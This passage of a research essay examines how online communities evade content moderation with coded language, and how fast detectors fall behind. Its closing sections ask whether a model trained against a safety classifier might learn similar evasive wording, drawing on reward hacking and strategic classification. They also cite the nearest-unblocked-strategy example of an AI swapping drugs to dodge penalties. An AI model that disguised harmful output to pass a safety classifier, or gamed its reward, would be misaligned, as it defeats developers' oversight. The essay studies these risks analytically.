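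A code works only among readers who know it. Closing a forum scatters those readers, while blocking a tag leaves them following each other, with a shared reason to find a new word. This may explain much of the difference between the closed forum and Instagram. No study has compared the two measures directly, though, and the communities also differed. Many people in Instagram's eating-disorder communities were ill and looking for company, which users of a forum for insults needed less.

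Some users reacted badly even though slur use fell on average. In *The Great Ban*, Cima and colleagues (2024) analysed 16 million comments by 17,000 users affected by the 2020 ban. Average toxicity fell by 6.6% among those who stayed, but 5% of users became more than 70% more toxic. *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) puts the average fall at 4.1% and also finds that about 5% of users became significantly more toxic. Toxicity scores respond to swearing and insults as well as slurs, so these smaller falls are compatible with a 20% fall in slurs. A 70% rise can also be small in absolute terms for someone who started from a very low level. Still, some people probably did get worse after moderation, as Georgia Tech's headline suggests.

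Cima and colleagues also report that 15.6% of the affected users left Reddit. Much of this may be ordinary turnover. In the 2015 study, 10% to 16% of the matched users became inactive even though their forums stayed open. Di Lizia and Shevchenko found no visible difference in departures between affected and unaffected users in 2020.

Users who leave may take the harm elsewhere. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found that 1,536 usernames from the fat-shaming forum also appeared on Voat, a rival site where both banned communities regrouped and carried on as before. They conclude that the 2015 ban worked for Reddit but probably did not make the internet as a whole less hateful. After the 2020 ban, Di Lizia and Shevchenko saw no matching surge of new members on Parler, then the largest right-wing alternative platform, but they could not follow individuals from one site to another.

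### Eating-disorder talk on three platforms

Eating-disorder communities might respond to moderation differently from hate forums. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (Lerman, Chu and colleagues, 2024) compared eating-disorder communities on X (formerly Twitter), TikTok and Reddit. X had the weakest moderation. TikTok directed people to sources of help when they searched for certain terms, and Reddit had banned forums that promoted eating disorders in 2018.

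The team collected 2.6 million posts from X and 14,816 videos from TikTok using the same search terms, which covered dieting and body image as well as eating disorders. They also collected about 396,000 posts and comments from 46 Reddit forums on related subjects. They then mapped which tags people used together, which X users shared each other's posts, and which Reddit forums mentioned each other.

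On X, tags that glorify eating disorders formed a dense cluster with tags about self-harm. Users who promoted eating disorders mostly shared each other's posts and had little contact with anyone else. On TikTok, eating-disorder tags were more often about recovery and were close to tags about body acceptance. Reddit's eating-disorder forums had many links to forums on fitness, weight loss and mental health. Lerman and colleagues conclude that moderation disrupts the groups that draw people deeper into an eating disorder.

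The comparison is consistent with that conclusion but can't establish it. The platforms differ in their users and design as well as their moderation, and the team had no data from before the rules took effect. The search would also have missed videos from any TikTok users who had moved to spellings that weren't on the list of search terms. Strict moderation would therefore produce a cleaner sample whether it had reduced the harm or driven it into new codes. The team also analysed only the text that accompanied the videos.

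The TikTok sample included some misspelled tags, apparently meant to avoid moderation, that led to videos about recovery. Yet the text of posts with such tags scored as more toxic than that of other posts. The scores don't resolve this conflict, because toxicity classifiers often react to swearing and frank accounts of distress. On X, posts that attacked the promotion of eating disorders scored as toxic for the same reason. The misspellings may therefore be another case of people using coded language in harmless posts because they fear being flagged by mistake.

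This problem affects the Reddit evidence less, because the team sampled whole forums, so a respelled word would not have kept a post out. But the data start in January 2019, two months after Reddit closed several eating-disorder forums. Feuston, Taylor and Piper, who were studying these communities at the time, saw members of the closed forums join others elsewhere (*Conformity of Eating Disorders through Content Moderation*, 2020). Reddit may look healthier partly because those members had left.

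Feuston and colleagues also interviewed 20 people with eating disorders who had lost posts, accounts or communities to moderation. They described losing support from others, as well as personal posts that they had used to reflect on their illness. The researchers recruited only people who had experienced moderation, so the interviews can't show how common such losses are. But they show that a fall in posts about eating disorders doesn't necessarily mean a fall in harm. Lerman and colleagues' data show the same ambiguity. Even in the groups on X that promoted eating disorders, replies expressed more affection than the posts they answered, as you would expect in a support group.

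### Posts with no coded word in them

Studies that collect posts by tag miss untagged posts, a gap Gerrard set out to fill. Instagram blocked searches for certain tags but not for people, so Gerrard searched for accounts with the restricted terms in their names or profile descriptions and found 96, of which 74 were public. On Tumblr, Gerrard followed eating-disorder topics and found another 50 users through the platform's blog suggestions.

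| | Posts examined | Posts with a hashtag |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 1,612 | 561 (35%) |
| Tumblr | 1,000 | 218 (22%) |
| Both | 2,612 | 779 (30%) |

Gerrard recognised the remaining posts by other signs. Many users listed their current and target weights in their profiles, as people with ordinary fitness accounts also do. Others wrote that they were "not pro-anything", which Gerrard reads as a message to moderators. These signs became clear to Gerrard only after looking at a great many posts, so a paid moderator with a few seconds for each post would probably miss them.

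Evasion doesn't always require a code. The owners of the Instagram accounts had put restricted terms in their names or profiles in plain spelling, and Instagram's search for people still returned the accounts because of a gap in the filter's coverage.

Gerrard thinks users probably left out tags because they knew the platforms were watching them. The numbers alone can't show this, because Gerrard had no earlier sample from the same users and no comparison with people who post about other things, many of whom may not use tags either. But if even some users did stop tagging, part of the 52% fall in the blocked tags came from people who kept posting the same material. Neither the roots nor the variants in the 2016 study would include their untagged posts.

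An untagged post can still find readers because platforms recommend posts. Pinterest emailed Gerrard suggestions almost daily, some of them for eating-disorder content, and Instagram began recommending posts similar to those Gerrard had saved. Recommendations weaken the trade-off between passing a filter and reaching an audience, because a post can reach readers without containing a word they know to search for. Gerrard concludes that blocked searches and warnings may protect curious newcomers but do little for people already in these networks.

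Short videos have since made the wording even less important. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (Shaveet, Sramek and colleagues, 2026) describes a video of an empty bowl, set to a slow song about wanting a perfect body, with the word "breakfast" on the screen and one hashtag that has an innocent technical meaning outside the community. A viewer who knows the community understands these elements together, but a filter that checks each one separately has no reason to flag any of them. The platform can't block the hashtag without also blocking everyone who uses it in the ordinary sense.

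The meanings of images and songs also change with fashion, so a classifier trained on last year's videos may not recognise this year's. Shaveet and colleagues propose a collection of labelled videos that would be kept up to date. People who come across such videos in their feeds, including some in recovery from an eating disorder, would explain the current references, and clinicians would then judge whether the message promotes a disorder. The team has built a smaller collection of TikTok videos that covers one year, and is working on a system to keep such a collection current. The example shows how platforms' filters can miss these videos, but the team has not measured how many they miss.

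More direct evidence comes from what platforms recommend. Shaveet and colleagues cite an estimate that TikTok's algorithm delivers over 4,000% more videos promoting eating disorders to people with an eating disorder than to people without one. In 2026, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group, opened TikTok accounts posing as 13-year-old boys and followed the recommendations. *Protect Kids from Online Harm* reports that by the second hour, one in four recommended posts broke TikTok's own rules, including posts about extreme diets and self-harm. The group was campaigning for new legislation and judged for itself which posts broke the rules. Its figure also covers all rule-breaking posts, coded or not, so it doesn't show how many got through because of a code and how many TikTok would have missed in plain words.

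## How fast do detectors fall behind?

Detectors lag behind new codes because it takes time for moderators to notice a code, for people to label examples of it, and for engineers to train and release an updated detector.

### From first use to an updated filter

The best-known dated example of a coded symbol being noticed late is the antisemitic use of three pairs of parentheses around a name to single out its owner as Jewish. Mic's *The Neo-Nazi (((Echoes))) Symbol Is Officially Hate Speech* traced the mark to a 2014 episode of a white supremacist podcast. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL, 2016), an American organisation that fights antisemitism, added it to a public database of hate symbols on June 6, 2016, about two years after the episode.

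ADL listed the mark two years after its first use, but the harm went unnoticed for less time than that. According to ADL's database entry, the mark was relatively uncommon until the spring of 2016, when people began using it in replies to Jewish journalists. Mic investigated, and ADL listed the mark within a few months of that surge. A week before the listing, Google had removed a browser extension that put the mark around names, after ADL and others complained, so the listing date is only a rough guide to when companies knew about it.

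The publicity then made the mark harder to filter. Thousands of people put the parentheses around their own names in solidarity, so a filter that matched the mark would have flagged them along with the people harassing journalists.

Some delay in noticing coded language is useful. WHYY's *The ‘OK’ hand gesture is now listed as a symbol of hate* describes how white supremacists took up a hoax about the gesture and over a couple of years made it a real signal. If the ADL had listed the gesture at the start, it would have labelled a joke as a hate symbol.

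The best-dated case for labelling is Operation Google. Twitter users replaced the names of ethnic and religious groups with innocent words, many of them the names of internet companies. In *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*, Magu, Joshi and Luo (2017) collected tweets from September 23, 2016, the reported date of first use. They labelled 1,999 tweets by hand, 1,048 of them hateful, and trained a simple classifier on the words around the code. Their paper appeared in March 2017, so a small team went from a code's first use to a working detector in about six months, and labelling took only part of that time.

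The detector was accurate on 79% of the labelled tweets. It missed 17% of the hateful ones and flagged 25% of the harmless ones. These false alarms would cause trouble in practice because most people who write "Skype" mean the app. If 100 of every 1,000 tweets containing the code words were hateful, the detector would flag 83 of those and about 223 harmless tweets, for a precision of 27%. Six months after the code appeared, the detector was accurate enough to pick out tweets for a person to check, but hardly accurate enough for a platform to let it remove them.

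Figures for deployment come from Meta. Its *Harmful content can evolve quickly* (2021) gives several months as the usual time to collect and label examples of a new type of harmful content. It also introduced Few-Shot Learner, a system that needs far fewer examples, or none, and adapts within weeks. Neowin and Machine Learning Times reported Meta's figures as about six weeks, down from about six months.

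Those figures combine the time spent on labelling and deployment, which Meta did not report separately. They exclude the time it takes to notice a problem, because they start when the company knows what it wants to catch. They also describe how long it takes to enforce a new rule, such as Meta's ban on posts that discourage COVID-19 vaccination. Updating a detector to catch a new word for something the rules already cover might be quicker.

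A filter that takes a written policy as input, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, avoids most of the labelling and retraining. For platforms that use such filters, most of the remaining delay is the time it takes to notice new coded language, and this is the delay we have the least evidence about.

### Testing old classifiers on later posts

Researchers can study the problem more systematically by training a classifier on posts from one period and testing it on later posts. Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, using five collections of posts in four languages.

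They split each collection in two ways, at random and by date. For the random split, they trained the classifier on 70% of the posts and tested it on another 15%, so the training data covered every period. For the split by date, they trained it on the earliest 70% and tested it on the latest 15%. They kept the proportion of abusive posts the same throughout. The difference between the two results estimates how much worse the classifier performs when its training data lacks recent posts.

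The table gives F1 and the missed share of abusive posts for the best trained classifier on each collection.

| Posts | Period covered | F1, random split → split by date | Missed share, random split → split by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tweets, sexism and racism | 33 months | 87.6 → 74.7 | 16% → 60% |
| Italian tweets, hate speech | 26 months | 74.9 → 65.1 | 50% → 69% |
| Spanish tweets, hate speech | 10 months | 73.4 → 72.7 | 45% → 58% |
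| English tweets, general abuse | 10 days | 92.1 → 91.4 | 16% → 23% |
| Chinese Weibo posts, sexism | 8 years | 77.5 → 76.8 | 36% → 25% |

A classifier can miss much more abuse as its training data gets older. In the 33-month collection, the classifier missed about one in six abusive tweets when the data was split at random and three in five when it was split by date. It flagged fewer tweets on the split by date, but a larger share of those were abusive. Its precision on abusive tweets therefore rose from 83% to 88%, and a platform that tracked only precision would have recorded an improvement.

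F1 can hide the same problem. On the Spanish tweets, it fell by less than a point, although the missed share rose by 13 points. Small differences in this table may have little to do with new language, because the missed share also rose by about six points on the English tweets from a ten-day period, when vocabulary can't have changed much.

The trained classifier probably did worse on the latest tweets in the 33-month collection because of what it had learned from the earlier ones, not because the latest tweets were harder to judge. Jin and colleagues also tested OpenAssistant, a language model that they gave instructions but did not train on these tweets. It did better on the latest tweets (71.5) than on the random sample (64.3), perhaps because the latest tweets contained more swearing.

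An Italian study of hate speech about immigrants, by Florio and colleagues (2020), supports the same conclusion. According to Jin and colleagues' summary, adding training posts from close to the test period greatly improved the classifier, while adding more posts regardless of date did not. *HALTT* (2026), which builds a historical dictionary of hateful terms, cites that study among others as consistently showing sharp drops in performance on posts far from the training period. "Consistently" is too strong, because the Chinese classifier missed a smaller share of the later posts in a collection spanning eight years.

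More recent work tests language models without first training them on a particular dataset. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) had 20 models and moderation tools label Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. The F1 of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 76 on hateful posts from 2017 and 60 on those from 2022, and most of the other models also did worse on later posts. The team suggests that models rely too heavily on older meanings of words.

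The published scores allow a rough check of that explanation, which the team did not make. F1 on hateful posts falls when such posts become rarer, even if the model is as good as before, because false alarms then outnumber a smaller set of correct flags. One small model, FLAN-T5-small, scored zero on hateful posts every year, apparently because it labelled everything harmless. Its F1 on harmless posts therefore depends only on the fraction p of posts that were harmless:

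F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

That score rose from 67 to 83, which implies that hateful posts fell from about 50% of the sample in 2017 to about 29% in 2022. With those proportions, GPT-4o's scores imply that it missed about 19% of hateful posts in both years, while the share of harmless posts it wrongly flagged rose from about 31% to about 36%. By the same calculation, Perspective API missed about 65% of hateful posts in both years. If these estimates are right, F1 fell mainly because the mix of posts changed, and neither system missed a noticeably larger share of hateful posts in 2022 than in 2017.

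GPT-4o's training data also ran to October 2023, later than any of the posts. The data could therefore have covered the language of every year tested, so even a real decline in performance across those years would not have shown the model falling behind new language.

### New codes or new topics?

A classifier can do worse on later posts because people have started hiding what they mean or because the subject has changed. In the 33-month collection, the clearest change was in subject. Many of the later abusive tweets attacked contestants on an Australian cooking show, *My Kitchen Rules*, without using coded language. The annotators knew the show and recognised abuse of its female contestants as sexist. The contestants' names were rare in the classifier's training data, and it often labelled the tweets harmless, though it did better when they also contained an ordinary word for women.

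Using the show as one of the search terms for collecting tweets made this worse. The Chinese collection came from general searches such as "feminism" and "gender discrimination", which may be why its classifier's performance declined so little over time. A measured rate of decay therefore depends partly on how researchers chose the posts.

To test the explanation, Jin and colleagues removed words tied to particular topics and repeated the experiment. The gap in F1 between the random split and the split by date shrank from 12.9 points to 9.7. The team concluded that changing topics caused most of the loss, but removing the words closed only a quarter of the gap. Even that overstates the benefit, because the classifier got worse on both splits. F1 fell by 5.9 points on the random split and by 2.6 on the split by date. In a milder version of the experiment, F1 on the later tweets rose by just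 0.3 points.

The cooking show still convincingly explains many individual errors. But removing names doesn't give a classifier the knowledge it lacks, so the experiment can't cleanly separate the loss due to topics from the rest.

Other studies also found large effects from events. *No Time Like the Present* (2022), a study of comment moderation, attributes much of the decline in its classifiers to the sudden arrival of COVID-19 and its vocabulary. Classifiers trained on later comments lost little or no performance when tested on earlier ones, perhaps because news stories keep building on old vocabulary. *Building for Tomorrow* (2022), which compared several kinds of text, found that classifiers for book reviews held up better than classifiers for collections with a wider range of subjects.

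The Persian collection in *ParsHate* (2026) gives the most direct evidence that scores can fall without any evasion. A language model trained on tweets from 2020 to early 2023 did worse on tweets from earlier years. Evasion can't explain the drop, because a tweet from 2013, for example, was written before the classifier existed. Training on all the years together gave steadier results.

To isolate the effect of new vocabulary, Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested detectors on 341 pairs of sentences. One sentence in each pair used an ordinary expression and the other used a recent coinage with the same meaning, such as "doomscrolling". A perfect detector would give both sentences the same label. Six of the 20 systems changed their label for more than 10% of pairs, and the worst did so for 16%. GPT-4o changed its label for 9.4% of pairs and Perspective API for 2.9%.

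These figures count changes in both directions, so a harmless sentence relabeled hateful counts as much as a hateful one relabeled harmless. A system that labels everything harmless also gets a perfect zero. People invented the new words to name things and hoped everybody would understand them, so the words were not codes. The experiment shows that an unfamiliar word can by itself change a detector's label, but a word chosen to mislead the detector might do so more often.

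Detectors also fall behind when existing words change meaning. Jin and colleagues describe work by McGillivray and others (2022), who listed words that had gained or lost an offensive meaning between 2019 and 2020 and used the list to improve detection with a smaller, older training set. As with the coinages, most of these changes can be explained without a filter. None of these experiments measures how much of a classifier's decline comes from deliberate codes.

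### How well do language models recognise codes?

Much of the research on language models and coded language concerns dogwhistles, expressions with an ordinary meaning for the public and a second meaning for a particular group. The second meaning need not be hateful. For example, American politicians have used "wonder-working power" to signal a shared faith to Evangelical Christians.

In *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023), Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues collected 340 dogwhistles and asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model now several generations old, what they meant. They tried twelve versions of the prompt, some of which defined "dogwhistle" or hinted that the expression "secretly" meant something. One author checked all 5,760 answers by hand.

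| | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Without a definition | 8.5% | 29.6% |
| With a definition | 43.7% | 54.3% |

The percentages are the shares of answers that included the hidden meaning. For 80% of the dogwhistles, at least one of the twelve prompts elicited that meaning. GPT-3 had therefore learned many of these meanings in training but rarely gave them unless the prompt included an instruction to look for a hidden meaning. A filter that only classifies posts as harmful or harmless could miss a code whose meaning the model would give if prompted for it.

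GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning in 29% of its answers about expressions from the internet, compared with 56% for those from formal politics. When the team asked it to list dogwhistles, it produced 69% of the formal ones in the collection but only 13% of the online ones. Formal dogwhistles have a long history in books and newspapers, while online codes are newer and often explained only by the people who use them.

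Mendelsohn and colleagues also tested Perspective API, a widely used toxicity filter, with 237 templates for hateful sentences. It gave lower toxicity scores on average when a known dogwhistle replaced the ordinary name of the targeted group. The test did not measure how long the filter would take to recognize such codes.

Newer models do much better at spotting known types of code. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) had two trained people label 2,000 TikTok and Bluesky posts, most of them from 2026, and found coded language in 45%. The team then asked three language models which posts contained it. Every prompt included four worked examples. Some also described ways people encode meaning, such as respelling, sound-alikes and emoji, using either the team's own list of eleven mechanisms or one of four earlier lists.

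| Accuracy | Examples only | With the team's list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5% | 84.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 83.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8% | 82.8% |

The list helped all three models, but by as little as one point. Some earlier, less complete lists gave worse results than using no list, probably because a model treats a partial list as complete and passes whatever the list leaves out. Moderators who write known codes into a policy would run the same risk.

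Finding the coded words was harder than judging whether a post contained any. GPT-5.4 found 48% of the coded expressions with examples only and 62% with the team's list of mechanisms. Its precision fell from 79% to 71%, so part of the improvement came from flagging more. On 800 Chinese Google Maps reviews that another team had collected and labelled, the list raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points, even though it had not been adapted to Chinese. A description of mechanisms seems to help most where a model does worst without one.

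Context can also help. *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!* (2025), a study of language that young people find hurtful, found that GPT-4o and the Chinese model GLM-4 showed more promise when the prompt included information about the message as well as its words. A filter that processes each post in isolation lacks that information.

Firoozfar and colleagues also trained two simple classifiers to detect coded posts, then imitated the arrival of new codes by testing them on posts whose search keywords had not appeared in training. The classifiers reached about 68% accuracy, compared with 55% for labeling every post uncoded. Language models did far better, but many of the codes could have appeared in their training data, so this isn't a clean test of how they handle new codes. The team found some of the posts using a list of terms drawn partly from earlier studies. The study did not measure whether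 the posts were harmful.

Young people's slang is a harder test, because it changes quickly and adults write little about it. In *Understanding Gen Alpha Digital Language*, Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025) took 100 recent expressions from games, social media and videos and tested whether GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3 could detect harassment and manipulation that used them. They report "critical comprehension failures". According to 404 Media, the study compared the models with young people, parents and professional moderators, and Mehta herself was about to start ninth grade. Young people took part in the research, which gave the team access to meanings that outsiders might have missed. But the expressions were chosen because they were recent and difficult, so the results can't be used to estimate how often a filter fails on ordinary posts. All four models also now have much stronger successors.

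Recognising a code when a prompt points to it is easier than discovering one that nobody has reported. Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024) tested discovery in *Making FETCH! Happen* by giving each system a large collection of posts and a fifth of the known dogwhistles in it, then asking it to find the rest. They scored the results with a version of F1 that puts more weight on precision, because a person would have to check every suggestion.

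Older methods look for words that appear in similar surroundings to the known codes. The best of them scored 5.9 out of 100 on an easy collection, in which every post contained a dogwhistle, and at most 2.5 on more realistic ones. The easy collection came from *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024), which used language models to separate coded from ordinary uses of dogwhistles. The team's own system, EarShot, finds posts that resemble those with known codes, then uses a language model or other software to pick out suspicious expressions. It scored 23.3 on the easy collection, 5.7 on posts from the social network Gab, and 4.6 on posts from Twitter.

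In the Twitter results, the most precise version of EarShot was right about one suggestion in ten, but found only about 1.5% of the hidden dogwhistles. Another version found 60% of them, but fewer than one suggestion in a hundred was correct, so a moderator would have to check more than 100 expressions to find each real code. The newest codes were among the hardest to find, along with emoji and phrases that most people use innocently.

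A system would lose points for discovering a real code missing from the researchers' list, even though the purpose is to find such codes. But the test is also generous, because the "unknown" codes were already in a public glossary that the language models could have read. Those models had only 7 to 13 billion parameters, so the scores are probably a poor guide to what the best models could now find. They do show that a system can recognise many published codes and still be of little help in noticing new ones.

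### How many codes are undetected at once?

A lag matters more when people invent codes faster. Little's law, a result from the theory of queues, connects the two:

L = λ × W

L is the average number of items in a system, λ (lambda) is the average number that arrive per month, and W is the average number of months each one stays. If 20 customers an hour enter a shop and each stays for half an hour, the shop has 10 customers in it on average. In content moderation, a code enters the system when people start using it and leaves when the filter can catch it.

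Chancellor and colleagues counted 672 lexical variants of 17 restricted Instagram tags. That averages about 22 new variants a month over the roughly 31 months between the restrictions and the end of their data.

| Average time to detection | Variants in use and undetected |
|---|---|
| Two weeks | about 11 |
| Six weeks | about 33 |
| Three months | about 65 |
| Six months | about 130 |

By this arithmetic, moving from Meta's older systems to Few-Shot Learner would cut the number of undetected variants by three quarters if noticing them took no time. But noticing a variant does take time, which adds to the total delay. If a platform took three months to start detecting a new variant, including two months to notice it, about 43 of the 65 undetected variants would be ones that nobody at the platform knew about. Faster labelling or deployment would not reduce that number.

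The calculation assumes that new codes arrive steadily and that the rates stay constant over the period. Real codes may come in bursts. The Operation Google words appeared together, and their use peaked around October 4, 2016, less than two weeks after the first reported case. When Magu and colleagues later looked at the users who posted them most, they found no new code words. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* sorts the coded terms in its videos into 13 types and describes them as stable expressions that the community recognises. In cases like these, a filter could catch up once and stay up to date for some time.

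Twenty-two a month is probably too high for deliberate codes, since some variants were accidental misspellings and some existed before the restrictions. Users also abandon some codes without the filter having blocked them. A classifier may catch a simple respelling on its first day, which lowers the average time to detection. The number of codes also doesn't show how much harmful content the filter misses, because one popular code can appear in more harmful posts than 60 rare ones.

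A more serious difficulty is that λ may depend on W. If people invent a new code whenever the old one stops working, faster detection will produce more codes. Cutting the lag from three months to two weeks would leave 65 variants undetected if users responded by inventing them six times as fast. Nobody has measured how strongly users respond to faster detection, although this determines how much a platform gains from it.

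Evidence about the lag itself is also largely anecdotal. No study has followed a representative set of codes from first use to reliable detection, so the available figures come from a few famous hate symbols and one company's description of its own product. Researchers have measured much more carefully how trained classifiers decline on later posts, and in some datasets the decline is steep. But they have not shown how much of it evasion causes. Changes in what people discuss may also contribute, since the best-documented case involved a cooking show.

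## In what ways is a model in training like a community under moderation?

A moderated community and a model in training both produce large amounts of text. A filter penalises some of it, and the text that passes tends to become more common. This resemblance is the reason to expect a model to develop something like algospeak, but the two systems differ in ways that change the prediction.

| | Community under moderation | Model in training | What the difference predicts |
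|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the harmful meaning | Writers bring it with them | Only other rewards or starting habits favour it | Less evasion, unless something else favours harmful content |
| Feedback | Occasional removals, often unexplained | A score for every answer | Changes that track the classifier's real errors |
| New forms | People invent and copy them | Random sampling turns them up | Familiar codes more often than new ones |
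| Readers | People who share some context | Perhaps only the graders | Codes that people may find harder to read |
| Updates to the filter | Platforms keep revising it | Developers often leave it fixed | One shift instead of a continuing race |

### Where the pull toward harm comes from

Someone who writes "unalive" already wanted to say something about death. If the plain word might lose them their audience, they look for another one, because dropping the subject would defeat the purpose of posting. A model trained only on a classifier's score has no such purpose, and the reward doesn't favour a harmful answer over a refusal with the same score. The model will behave like the writer only if something else favours the harmful content.

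A second reward can have that effect. Some developers mix in rewards that discourage refusals, and a harmful answer that the classifier passes can then earn more than a refusal. Lee and colleagues applied their helpfulness reward only to harmless and borderline prompts, so their set-up did not reward the model for satisfying a harmful request.

The model's starting habits matter too. If a model often complies with harmful requests when training starts, the KL penalty slows its movement away from harmful answers. Models also differ in how readily they pick up bad habits. The research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems to study how models learn to cheat for reward. *Investigating reward hacking* reports that getting models to cheat through reinforcement learning was harder than expected. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalize cheating from one problem to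 another. When the group trained models on examples instead, OpenAI's gpt-oss models did so much more readily. This result suggests that the same reward could affect models differently, although cheating on code is not the same as writing harmful text.

Harmful content can also spread because it tends to accompany something the judge rewards. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, analyse this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average level of a trait. For a trait that is visible in the text of an answer, the equation reduces to

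ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

where s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, T is the average of s over the model's answers, and ω is an answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive when answers with more of the trait gain more probability than the rest, even if the reward takes no account of the trait.

The team tested this by training a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included an answer suggested by another person, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. With four options, a suggestion that is right half the time is twice as likely to be correct as a random guess, so the model was often rewarded for following it. A safety classifier could have a similar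 effect. If it gave better scores to answers in a calm, technical tone, for example, training could favour harmful answers in that tone over harmless ones in another.

The Price equation normally has a second term for changes within individuals, such as a Reddit user who starts writing more politely. That term is zero for a model's output, because a harmful text stays harmful whichever version of the model produces it. Every change in the output is therefore a change in the mix of answers, whereas the studies of Instagram and Reddit had to distinguish changes in people from changes in the mix of people.

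### Strategic classification

Economists and computer scientists have a formal model of people who change themselves to satisfy a classifier. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe a game in which a designer publishes a classifier f that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each person. Someone with features x can change them to y at a cost c(x, y), and chooses the y that maximises

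f(y) − c(x, y)

Moving from rejection to acceptance raises a person's payoff by 2, so a rejected person changes their features only if reaching some acceptable set lowers the payoff by less than 2, and then picks the set that lowers it least. For instance, if a school admits children partly by the number of books at home, because that number predicts success, parents can buy many books that nobody will read.

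The cost function is where the writer's purpose enters. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from a Brazilian review site and treated removing a link to malware as expensive, because the message is useless to the spammer without it. These invented costs show how much that matters for coded language:

| Option | Classifier's verdict | Committed writer | Indifferent writer |
|---|---|---|---|
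| Plain wording | −1 | cost 0, total −1 | cost 0, total −1 |
| Coded wording | +1 | cost 0.5, total 0.5 | cost 0.5, total 0.5 |
| Harmless subject | +1 | cost 1.8, total −0.8 | cost 0.1, total 0.9 |

Under moderation, a writer who is committed to a message puts it in code, while an indifferent writer changes the subject. In training, the KL penalty also discourages change, but it depends on how unlikely the new answers were under the starting model, not on how much of the meaning they lose. If the starting model already refuses some harmful requests, the penalty is small for refusing and large for using an unusual code. A model trained only on a classifier's score is therefore closer to the indifferent writer.

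Hardt and colleagues also show how a designer can allow for gaming in advance. Their efficient method works when the cost of a set of features doesn't depend on how a person arrives at it, as with the price of books. Codes don't fit that pattern, because "seggs" can easily replace "sex" but can't replace "kill". For cost functions in general, they prove that no efficient method can always get close to the best classifier, unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that it is hard even to find a classifier that small changes can't improve.

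### Nearest unblocked strategy

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described a similar pattern in AI systems. According to Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, if a system's best option is X and its designers penalise X, the new best option may be the most similar one that the penalty misses. In the page's example, programmers build an AI to make people happy, and it plans to give them heroin. When they penalise that, it switches to cocaine. When they penalise every drug on the official list, it looks for a new drug, and later it plans to pay people to administer the heroin.

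Yudkowsky expects this because a category can be easy to name but very hard to specify. "Poisonous" is one word, but no short description of molecules picks out all the poisonous ones. A penalty built from examples will therefore leave gaps, and a system that searches more widely will find more of them. He concludes that designers should restrict a system to approved options instead of listing forbidden ones.

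People behave this way too. After a law bans a profitable practice, businesses often switch to a similar one that barely complies. The New Inquiry's *Tiktok LLM* similarly observes that when a taboo blocks one way of expressing a meaning, speakers create another.

The pattern requires three conditions. Whatever made X attractive must also make its neighbours attractive, the neighbours must be too numerous to list, and the designers must be unable to specify exactly what they value. All three hold when people want to discuss a restricted subject. The last two clearly hold for a model trained against a classifier, because an answer can be worded in endless ways and harm has no exact definition. But the first holds only if something other than the classifier makes harmful answers attractive, such as a reward for satisfying the request. A disguised answer then keeps most of what made the plain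 one attractive.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in a comment on the page that people were unlikely to build systems that maximise one thing subject to a list of ad hoc penalties, because the design looks doomed. Yudkowsky expected other designs to turn out to maximise something over a wide range of options too. Training on a mixture of helpfulness and a safety score is fairly close to the design Christiano thought people would avoid, although a trained classifier covers far more cases than a handwritten penalty. Rogero (2026) finds that more capable models exploit imperfect measures in more sophisticated ways, in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the institute Yudkowsky co-founded.

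### Scores instead of guesses

In strategic classification, people know the classifier, while users of a platform act on possibly mistaken beliefs about its filter. A model in training is an intermediate case. The training algorithm has no access to the classifier's inner workings, but it receives the classifier's actual verdict on every answer, of which there were 76,800 in each of Lee and colleagues' runs.

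A model in training can learn more from a graded score than from a pass-or-fail verdict. With a pass-or-fail reward, all eight answers received the same reward for 92% of the harmful prompts given to a Llama model, so those prompts taught it nothing. When the reward was the judge's probability, this happened for 70% to 75% of the prompts. A graded score distinguishes an answer that barely passes from one that passes easily, whereas a user whose post stays up never learns how close it came to removal. Training can therefore move in small steps toward either a blind spot in the judge or harmless answers. Better feedback speeds up learning but doesn't determine which of these the model learns.

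Human users often copy codes without testing them, so a code can spread even when the plain wording isn't penalized. Accurate feedback should at least prevent this mistake in a model. If a code spread during training, that would be fairly good evidence that the classifier scored the plain wording worse, though not proof, because a code can also spread by appearing alongside something else that scores well.

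### What sampling can find

A person can invent a code deliberately, but training can only reinforce a code after the model has produced it. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes models that found some exploits by chance, received a reward and then used them more.

Training can only reinforce answers that the model produces, so the number of samples limits which coded forms it can reinforce. In principle, a model can produce almost any text, because it gives every possible next word some probability, but very unlikely text may never appear during training. About 30,700 of the answers in each of Lee and colleagues' runs were responses to harmful prompts. If a coded form had a one-in-1,000 chance of appearing in each of those responses, it would turn up about 31 times. At one in a million, it would have only about a 3% chance of appearing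 even once.

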